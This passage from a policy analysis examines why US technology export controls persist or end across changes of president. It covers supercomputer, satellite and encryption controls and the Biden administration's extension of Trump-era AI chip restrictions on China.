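Feedback can break this pattern. In the model, a group's budget depends on its initial strength and on how far policy has moved its way. Suppose both groups start with 2 units, so the group on the left is too weak to get a law and the president moves policy to −1 alone. If that move adds 1.5 units to the left group's budget and takes 1.5 from its opponent's, the left group will have 3.5 units and its opponent 0.5 when the next president arrives, giving it the lead of 3 it needs.

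Foster's main example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department issued memos telling federal prosecutors largely to leave state-legal cannabis alone. A legal industry grew in Colorado, creating jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue, and pro-legalization groups began to spend much more on lobbying. In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memos. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not supported legalization in 2012, responded by blocking 20 Justice Department nominees over three months, until he received a promise that the department would not interfere with the state's industry. Two years after Sessions acted, federal enforcement against these businesses had not visibly resumed.

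By contrast, a rule that bars US funding for foreign organizations that promote or provide abortion has been ended or restored at nearly every change of party since Reagan. Foster thinks the rule did little to strengthen or weaken either side. His model fits both cases, but he chose them to illustrate it and has no independent way to measure the strength of feedback before a policy survives or fails. A critic could reasonably say that the cannabis policy survived because public opinion was already moving and the states had passed their own laws.

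Foster also applies the model to DACA, because participants' reliance on the program helped save it in the Supreme Court. Under ECRA, a company that has built its business around a chip control would have to use political pressure instead of the courts.

The selection argument fits chip controls only loosely. Regulation is the normal route under ECRA, so a control written by BIS doesn't imply that its supporters were too weak to get a law. The feedback argument applies more directly, but could work in either direction. A restriction on sales may create companies that profit from it, but it also gives every exporter that loses business a reason to fight it.

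### What close referendums reveal about persistence

A policy may last because it would have been popular anyway. If every plausible president would have restricted chip exports to China, the survival of Trump's restrictions is weak evidence that his decision mattered. To separate the effect of a decision from the effect of the policy's popularity, researchers need to compare places that adopted the policy with places that nearly did.

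The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed in US state referendums with ones that narrowly failed, according to *Persistence in policy* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He traced more than 800 state policies voted on since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent is probably much like one that gets 49.5 percent, except that only the first becomes law, so comparing the two groups years later gives a good estimate of the effect of passing the policy. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

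Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of policies that had narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed in later attempts during the first few decades, which narrowed the gap, but after that it stopped closing. The results were similar across policy topics, and policies with large effects on state budgets were no less persistent than those with small ones.

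Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. A proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterward interest returns to normal, and the voters' decision stands because few people care enough to reopen it. Policies that had received more news coverage, or that directly affected more people, were less persistent. He found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built up their own support over time. This is some evidence against Foster's account, although state referendums cover many subjects where no industry stands to grow.

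Policies also seem to persist less when they are easy to negotiate over. Supporters of a defeated 3 percent tax, for example, can come back with a 2 percent version. Freitas-Groff found signs of this for taxes and for legislation in Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. His evidence for this is thinner than for his main result.

On both counts, chip controls look less durable than a typical referendum policy. BIS can change a performance threshold, a quota, a list of countries or a review standard without abandoning the control, so a compromise is always available. Chip controls also still get attention. Nvidia has a reason to revisit the rules whenever it designs a new product, and China can raise them in any trade negotiation. Neglect might still protect an obscure restriction on a component or a small company, but probably not the rules on leading AI chips.

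The 40-point estimate shouldn't be applied to BIS rules, because undoing a successful referendum usually takes another vote by the public or a legislature, while BIS can rewrite a control whenever the administration decides to. The mechanism behind the estimate is still useful. When a policy drops off the agenda, its survival no longer depends on whether current officials would have chosen it.

### Evidence from economic sanctions

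Economic sanctions are the policy most similar to export controls that scholars have studied at length. Both restrict business with foreign countries or companies for political reasons, and US presidents can impose or lift many of them without a new law. The International Sanctions Termination dataset, by Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel, covers the end of sanctions imposed by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organizations from 1990 to 2018. Because it isn't limited to US sanctions, it includes many cases in which no president could have ended the sanctions alone.

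McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, tested whether sanctions are more likely to end when a country changes leaders. They found a strong effect in nondemocratic states and none in democracies. One plausible reason is that a new autocrat often depends on different supporters from the last one, while new democratic leaders have to satisfy much of the same public as their predecessors did.

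This agrees with Pfiffner and Lee's finding that a change of party barely alters the pace of revocations. If it carries over to chip controls, a new US president should not by itself make them much more likely to end. But an average across democracies can hide large differences between individual leaders. It also can't explain why a president reverses his own restrictions, because the leader hasn't changed. The result for nondemocracies has not yet applied to China, because Xi Jinping was in power at both the 2021 and 2025 US handovers.

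Sanctions also usually come with a demand, such as releasing prisoners or stopping a nuclear program. *Ending Economic Coercion* (Krustev and Morgan, 2011) treats them as a form of bargaining shaped by domestic politics in both countries. Bargaining can end with a concession from the target, a retreat by the sender or a deal. When a chip control is meant to keep computing power from China's military, there is no obvious concession China could make to end it, short of giving up the military use. If a president starts trading chip controls for access to minerals or a tariff truce, the controls become much more like sanctions, and their survival depends on what the other side offers.

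## What became of earlier US technology controls when governments changed?

The United States had been restricting technology exports to its rivals for about seventy years before it turned to China's chip industry. Those older controls resemble the chip rules more closely than executive orders or sanctions do, and several have ended. None of the four discussed in this section ended because a new president disagreed with the old one. They covered trade with the Soviet bloc, fast computers, commercial satellites and encryption.

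### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports. CoCom was still running in 1993, when Bill Clinton became the tenth president to hold office during its existence.

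CoCom closed in 1994 because, with the Soviet Union gone, its members could not agree on which countries to restrict. In 1996 they replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum that maintains lists of sensitive goods. National governments make every licensing decision, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

The allies sometimes wanted tighter rules than Washington did. In 1993, when Washington raised its limit on supercomputer exports under a separate agreement with Japan, the Japanese government protested and raised its own limit by less.

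### Fast computers

The computer controls are the closest precedent for the chip controls because they also depended on a single performance score, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export computers above 195 MTOPS, and by 1994 the limit was 1,500.

In 1995 Clinton announced a more elaborate system that sorted countries into four tiers. It took effect in January 1996. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a license. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, was under a near-total embargo. Most of the arguments were about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers there needed a license for machines above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one for machines above 7,000.

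Between those two limits, the system depended on the seller knowing who the buyer was, and it soon went wrong. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license.

Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The idea for tighter controls came from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* says it asked a House subcommittee to require licenses for all Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS. The House agreed by a large margin. The Senate voted 72–27 to commission a study instead, as Senator Rod Grams recalled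 in the debate on the *DOD Authorization Bill Conference Report* (1997). The two chambers compromised by requiring advance notice of these sales.

Under the compromise, a company that wanted to ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country first had to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the government's arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a license. Commerce also had to check on every such computer after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, the president had to send Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and national security, then wait 180 days. He could not remove China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan from the Tier 3 list.

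The administration fought the provision hard. Vice President Al Gore and the national security adviser lobbied members of Congress. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the provision's "absurdity" would soon become obvious. He had testified that US companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, so the burden was small at first.

Reinsch was right about the technology. By July 1999 the administration expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS within months, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999). It had also concluded that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control. Export rules briefly barred Apple from selling its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, to some 50 countries because it was too fast. Apple used the ban in its advertising, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing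 gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

Clinton and George W. Bush kept raising the limits for Tier 3:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

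Some of these took months to take effect because of the waiting period, which Congress shortened to 60 days in October 2000. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the level at which Congress had wanted to review each sale in 1997.

Besides faster chips, the controls had to contend with buyers linking ordinary computers into clusters. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the license limit was 28,000. One cluster pictured in the report was in India, a Tier 3 country. Later arguments often left out the auditors' caveat that a homemade cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, the operators had to do much of the scheduling and data handling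 by hand.

In January 2001, ten days before Clinton left office, his officials declared their approach to controlling computer hardware a failure. The Defense Department had spent about eighteen months looking for another way to control it and had found none. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), Reinsch told reporters that the new limit of 85,000 MTOPS was equivalent to 32 Pentium IIIs, which were common desktop processors. The officials wanted to control specialized military software instead. When a reporter asked whether software wouldn't cross borders more easily than computers, they answered that they meant large custom programs, mostly built on classified data, that weren't sold in shops.

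The Clinton administration would have preferred to drop most of the hardware controls, including those on Tier 3, according to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001). It said it did not do so because the incoming administration deserved a chance to review the proposal and the 1997 act required the government to keep using MTOPS for Tier 3. Clinton instead tripled the limit, asked Congress to repeal the law, and left further changes to Bush.

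Although Bush came from the other party, he went further in the same direction and more than doubled the limit within a year. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for an increase in August 2001, and the administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling 190,000-MTOPS servers widely by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) found that only Unisys was making such a machine that May and that some of the others had no plans to. Defense officials admitted that they had based the level on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US military's own computing needs.

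Advances in technology therefore only partly explain why the control ended. The explanation is hard to dispute for the least powerful computers, since no licensing office could have policed desktops. But the government loosened the rules on the most powerful ones before such machines were widely available, relying on claims from companies that wanted to sell them. The State Department replied that linking smaller computers into clusters made the control futile, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine.

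By then the control blocked very little anyway. In fiscal 2001 the Commerce Department approved 32 computer licenses worth $96.9 million and denied one, according to its report *High Performance Computers* (2002). The department returned another 39 applications, most often because the sale no longer needed a license.

Congress never repealed the 1997 provisions, and in May 2003 the House rejected an attempt to do so by 217 votes to 207. But Congress also did not stop the president from raising the performance limit until the provisions had little effect. GAO repeatedly found that the reports to Congress left out analysis the law required, but none of its findings reversed an increase. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported the same omission when Bush set a new limit and replaced MTOPS with a different measure, weighted teraflops.

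The provisions still operate. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the computer limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops in 2023, the commerce secretary sent Congress the required report on January 13 and the change took effect 60 days later. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) estimated that the increase would not change the number of license applications. The procedure has survived five changes of president, but the restriction Congress wrote in 1997 lost most of its effect within about four years.

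Chip controls face some of the same pressure, because a fixed performance score covers more ordinary products every year. The clustering problem also applies to chips, and BIS's lower threshold of 2023 may have been a response to it. The main difference is that only a few firms design and make the leading AI chips, so even an old AI chip can be hard to get elsewhere. Officials gave up controlling computers because many companies sold suitable processors in huge numbers through many distributors.

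### Commercial satellites

The opposite happened with communications satellites. In 1996 Clinton finished moving commercial ones from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Department's more lenient system. American manufacturers were already launching some of their satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but not very reliable. After launches failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the US companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate the causes.

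Knowledge used to fix a rocket that carries satellites can also help fix a missile. Allegations that the two companies had passed technology to China led the House to create a select committee in 1998 under Representative Christopher Cox. Its public report, released in May 1999, also criticized computer exports, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Before the committee finished, Congress used the fiscal 1999 defense act to return all commercial satellites and related parts to the munitions list from March 15, 1999. Clinton signed the act in October 1998 despite objecting to the satellite provision.

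Satellite manufacturers now needed State Department approval to export even minor components or to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. A foreign satellite with one listed American part also fell under US rules. Because the United States had an arms embargo on China, the change all but ended launches of American satellites there.

The same Congress had passed the computer provision only a year earlier, but that law let the president raise the computer limit after a report and a waiting period, while the satellite law gave him no way to move satellites back. The computer limit rose from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002, and the satellite restriction barely changed. Part of the difference comes from the products, since satellites never became a mass-market product. But satellite technology also spread, and European firms could build comparable satellites, so without the statute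 a president would probably have loosened the rules much sooner.

The restriction lasted through the rest of Clinton's presidency, both of Bush's terms and nearly all of Barack Obama's first, a period that included two changes of party in the White House. Obama's administration favored looser rules, and in 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the president move satellites again, but the Senate did not take it up. The defense act for fiscal 2013, which Obama signed in January 2013, restored that power, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in November 2014.

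The state of the industry and a 2012 risk assessment seem to have persuaded Congress to end this control on satellites. In the assessment, which Congress had ordered, the Defense and State departments concluded that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. That conclusion made it easier for members who did not want to appear weak on China to support the change.

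Industry groups said the US share of the world satellite market had fallen from about three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005, and blamed the munitions list. Foreign buyers did complain about delays and uncertainty. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, advertised satellites without controlled American parts and built one that a Chinese rocket launched in 2007.

The fall in market share does not show how much the law hurt American companies. The figures start four years before the law took effect, so they include losses it could not have caused. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also cut demand, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors with government support. Customers order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can shift the shares a lot. Still, American companies very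 likely lost some sales because of the law, and it gave foreign rivals a reason to design satellites without American parts.

Even the 2013 act did not loosen the rules for China, the country that had prompted them. It barred exporting the released satellites to China, North Korea and countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, or launching them there. The act mainly eased sales to other countries.

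### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, governments were its main users, and the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. By the 1990s, banks, software companies and online shops needed it too. The State Department generally let companies export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter.

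Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities, which a determined attacker with ordinary computers could search in the mid-1990s. The US government's own standard for commercial data used 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many keys. Because of the export limit, American companies had to either sell foreigners a weaker version of their products or use the weaker version everywhere.

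In November 1996 Clinton issued an executive order moving commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, which changed the office in charge more than the policy. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let police with legal authority obtain the keys. American companies and civil liberties groups opposed key recovery, and foreign customers had little interest in products that the US government could unlock.

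The Clinton administration gave up on strict encryption export controls in September 1999. A January 2000 rule let companies export encryption of any key length to nongovernment buyers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, usually after a single technical review. The rule greatly loosened the controls but kept some reporting requirements and some limits on sales to foreign governments.

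Industry lobbying alone can't explain the timing of the new policy, because software companies had wanted the same thing in 1993 and had not gotten it. They had lobbied for years, and by 1999 a majority of House members had cosponsored a bill that would have forced the administration to relax the rules. Officials therefore risked having Congress write the policy if they didn't do it themselves.

In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Many were weak, but at least 167 used strong methods, and anyone with an internet connection could download some of them. American restrictions were increasingly stopping American companies from selling encryption without stopping foreigners from getting it. The industry, which had complained about lost sales, could now also argue that the policy did not work.

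Security concerns had also come to support both sides of the debate. The FBI and the National Security Agency wanted the ability to read foreign and criminal messages as strongly in 1999 as they had in 1993, but weak encryption also left American companies and citizens exposed. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, which made it difficult to argue that 56-bit keys were enough to protect a bank.

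The courts added some pressure. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export rules violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. The case still threatened the rules in a way that ordinary lawsuits over export licenses do not, because Congress can't exempt an agency from the First Amendment.

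The availability of strong encryption from abroad probably decided the outcome, with industry providing the political pressure. If only American companies had offered it, the security agencies would have had a much better case for keeping the controls. Clinton relaxed them in the last full year of his second term, after defending the stricter policy for most of his presidency, so the change did not involve a new administration.

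George W. Bush took office a year later and kept the looser policy. It faced a serious test after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for a law to guarantee the government access to encrypted messages. Gregg dropped the idea within weeks, and the Bush administration did not restore the old export limits. By then web browsers around the world had strong encryption built in, and a new American rule could not have removed it.

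## Why did the Biden administration keep and extend Trump's chip controls?

Joe Biden could have dropped Donald Trump's chip controls when he took office in January 2021, but his administration kept the main restrictions on Chinese chip companies and in October 2022 added much broader ones on China as a whole. George W. Bush had also continued his predecessor's policy on computers and encryption, though that policy was to loosen controls.

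### What Biden inherited

Trump's first big restriction on a Chinese technology company lasted three months. ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and it barred American firms from supplying the company for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and soon stopped its main operations. In May Trump tweeted that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership, and BIS lifted the ban in July.

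The Senate tried to restore the ZTE ban through the annual defense bill, but the final version only stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment. The ban punished the company for breaking the law, so a settlement could end it. The ban also showed how badly losing American chips could hurt a large Chinese company.

Trump did not reverse the Huawei listing of May 2019, although it achieved little at first. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that there was a "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. BIS responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, cutting the company off from TSMC.

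In December 2020, a month before Trump left office, BIS also listed SMIC. According to CSIS, the listings aimed to keep Huawei and SMIC from designing and making 5G chips and any chips more advanced than 10 nanometers. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer.)

The Trump administration could not block exports of ASML's most advanced machines so directly. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the company to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the license lapse before ASML had shipped the machine.

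These measures still left a large gap. When Biden took office, a Chinese company that was not on a US list and had no military ties could buy Nvidia's best AI chips without a license.

### The 2021 handover

Tian He, a researcher in Shenzhen, wrote in 2021 that chip companies hoped Biden would review and perhaps reverse Trump's controls. In late 2020 their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the restrictions covered ordinary commercial chips with no security importance. It asked for a policy "narrowly targeted to specific items".

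The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI affects US security, also recommended targeted controls. The trade group used "targeted" to mean restricting fewer products, while the commission meant concentrating on chokepoints, which are products that China needed and could not get elsewhere. The commission's approach could justify much harsher restrictions on those products.

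In public, the new administration reviewed the chip supply chain, mainly because of shortages and America's dependence on foreign factories. It showed little interest in undoing the controls. At her confirmation hearing, Gina Raimondo, Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, would not promise to keep Huawei on the Entity List. After Republicans objected, she told senators in writing that she had no reason to believe the companies on the list shouldn't be there. In April 2021, BIS added seven more Chinese organizations that worked on supercomputers.

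The more important work was private. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden's team had instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment even before the inauguration. Several of the people involved came from CSET, the Georgetown center, where Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan had coauthored reports urging the US and its allies to restrict China's access to chips and equipment. Chris McGuire came from the AI commission. Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, and former officials describe him as a key architect of the new controls.

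The Biden administration kept Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List and kept the foreign direct product rule in force. In May 2024 it also tightened the Huawei restriction in practice, when BIS revoked some of the licenses that still allowed sales to the company, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm.

### From a relative lead to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of aim on September 16, 2022. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

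Suppose American firms make generation 10 of a chip and China may buy generation 8. Once American firms reach generation 12, the sliding scale would raise China's limit to generation 10, while the new aim would keep it at generation 8, widening the gap from two generations to four. Clinton and Bush had repeatedly raised the limit on computer exports as technology improved. Biden's officials set a performance threshold for AI chips in 2022 and did not raise it.

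Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains it as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while allowing broader trade with China to continue. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden instructed his staff to "use a scalpel", but to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition more broadly.

The slogan leaves open which technologies to restrict. Chhabra offered some criteria in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a public conversation held a week before the October rule. He said it made no sense to restrict something China could copy overnight or buy from a firm in another country. Chipmaking machines met the first test because they are extremely hard to reproduce, but they met the second only if allies cooperated. These criteria select technologies by how well a control would work, which gives a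 much shorter list than military relevance alone would.

### The October 2022 controls

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but his officials spent months trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to join. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could stock up. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One former official told The Wire China that the exercises made the need to move quickly clearer but did not cause the policy. Later that month, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licenses to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

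The full rule came out on October 7. Under the older approach, an exporter needed a license if the buyer was on a list or if the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this no longer worked because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell what a chip is for. The new rule required a license to export the covered chips to any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial.

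The rule combined its performance threshold with a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Developers train large AI models by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for this training.

For factories, BIS used manufacturing generations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists three kinds of Chinese plants that exporters could no longer supply without a license:

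- plants making processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below
- plants making working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or less
- plants making storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 or more layers

Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge plants owned by multinationals case by case, so a Korean or American company operating in China had a much better chance of getting equipment than a Chinese competitor.

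The rule also built on the older listings. BIS applied a new foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. The Obama administration had listed four of them over supercomputers it believed China used in nuclear weapons work. The Trump administration added others in 2019, and the Biden administration added more in April 2021. Concern about Chinese supercomputers had therefore lasted through two changes of party in the White House.

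The most restrictive provisions took effect within two weeks. When companies later complained that they had needed more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips and the October 2023 rule

Besides the A800, Nvidia designed the H800 for China. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 there because the 2022 rule restricted only chips that reached its thresholds for both processing power and connection speed.

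Officials argued for months about how to respond. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources, but the White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea. Raimondo did support several other tightening measures, including wider geographic coverage.

The October 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange test, so the A800's performance score alone was enough to restrict it. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. BIS said it wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry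 and Security Rule*.

A small chip that scored 2,000 and covered 300 square millimeters would have a density of 6.7 (2,000 ÷ 300), so it would be restricted. Without the density test, a Chinese company could have bought three of them, with a combined score of 6,000, instead of one A100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad and to other countries under US arms embargoes. To make diversion easier to spot, it also required licenses for sales to some further countries, though it expected to approve most of them. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also announced an exemption for chips in consumer products, so the rule wasn't stricter in every respect.

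BIS created a lighter tier for chips just below the main thresholds. An exporter had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below that tier. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, and the lighter tier began at 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training models but still very useful for running them.

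In December 2023, Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune 2023). But the Biden administration never restricted the H20. Raimondo reportedly considered acting against such chips and then backed down, according to *Continuity in Competition*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research center. Former Biden officials say they would eventually have acted. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

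BIS kept tightening the controls until the end of Biden's term, issuing rules on memory and equipment in December 2024 and on worldwide chip sales in January 2025.

### Why Biden kept the controls and went further

The simplest explanation is that both administrations saw China as a dangerous rival. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, interviewed 33 former Biden officials, who credited Trump with recognizing the challenge but thought he had left them an underdeveloped strategy. Biden also kept Trump's tariffs on more than $300 billion of Chinese imports, which fits this account. Carnegie acknowledges that the officials may have flattered themselves when describing their own work, but public records show the continuity in policy.

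Even so, officials with similar views of China disagreed about the controls. Raimondo, who helped write and enforce them, said late in Biden's term that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Trump's 2017 national security strategy named China as a rival, but he rescued ZTE the next year. Given these shared beliefs, it's unsurprising that Biden kept the Huawei and SMIC listings, but the beliefs can't explain why he restricted AI chip exports to all of China.

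Biden's choice of officials explains more of that step. The new controls closely resemble what Chhabra, Khan and their colleagues had recommended before joining the government. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* cites several former officials who considered Chhabra's skill and determination central to getting the strategy adopted. Some of these officials still have a stake in how people judge the policy. Chhabra now leads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, as ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes, and still argues for strong controls.

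The Wire China traces the plan behind the October 2022 rule to the think tank and the AI commission, so it would be misleading to describe the rule as a Trump draft that Biden's officials finished. A few people, including Liza Tobin at the NSC, did work on China policy under both presidents. But the main thing the plan took from the Trump administration was a legal method. McGuire said that Trump's officials had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to cut China off. Before 2020, a plan to stop TSMC from selling chips to China would have depended on an untested use of US law. Afterward, Biden's team could point to its use against Huawei, and the team soon used the same tool against Russia.

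Fear of looking weak probably mattered most in 2021. Removing Huawei from the list would have given Republicans an easy way to attack Biden, and Raimondo's written answer to senators suggests that the administration knew this. Keeping the company listed also had few drawbacks as long as BIS could keep licensing some sales to it. But Biden was willing to drop other Trump measures against China. In June 2021 he revoked orders to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Courts had blocked those orders, and Biden replaced them with a broader security review.

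Fear of criticism does not explain the 2022 controls well. Biden approved them months before the public knew about them, and they hurt some of America's most valuable companies. A president who only wanted to avoid criticism could have kept Trump's listings and added a few names. Republican pressure may have had more influence later. In a review published in 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting commercial interests ahead of national security. But the White House had its own reasons to close the A800 gap, so it is hard to tell how much the criticism mattered.

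AI gave officials a reason to control products that Trump had mostly left alone. His restrictions on Huawei were largely about phone networks, while Biden's controls covered the chips that train AI models. The AI commission had made its recommendations in 2021, and Chhabra mentioned large language models as a concern in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success can therefore help explain the tightening of October 2023 but not the original decision.

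Concern about AI also explains the design of the chip rule better than the other three explanations. The rule measures how fast data center chips exchange data, which an administration worried mainly about China's phone industry would have had little reason to do. But the October 2022 rule also cites nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, and officials had worried about Chinese supercomputers since at least 2015. AI seems to have made an existing concern much more urgent and widened it from a few Chinese laboratories to all of China.

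The evidence suggests that keeping Trump's controls and extending them had different causes. Biden kept the listings because his officials broadly agreed with them and removing them would have damaged him politically. He extended the controls because he appointed people who already had a plan for restricting China's AI development, and because Trump had shown them a legal way to do it.

### Did continuity hide a change of purpose?

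Many observers at the time thought Biden had started a new policy. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the October 2022 controls a "genuine landmark" in relations with China. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times, quoted in New Left Review's *Circuits of War*, thought they were far more threatening to Beijing than anything Trump had done and were clearly aimed at slowing China's economic development.

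One view is that Trump punished particular companies, while Biden tried to limit what China as a whole could do. *'An Act of War'* (Palmer 2023) quotes Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, as saying that the government had picked technologies in which China "should not advance" and that these would also drive future economic growth. BIS consistently gave military reasons for the controls. Both accounts can be true, because the same chips can train a model for a weapons laboratory or an online shop, and a rule that covers every buyer in China blocks both uses.

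Biden's chip controls were only a partial break with Trump's. When the first Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List, it was already trying to hold China's leading chipmaker at a fixed level of technology. This was much closer to Biden's aim than to the punishment of ZTE. Some of its officials had probably wanted what Biden later did. Trump was less consistent, and treated ZTE's punishment as something he could trade away.

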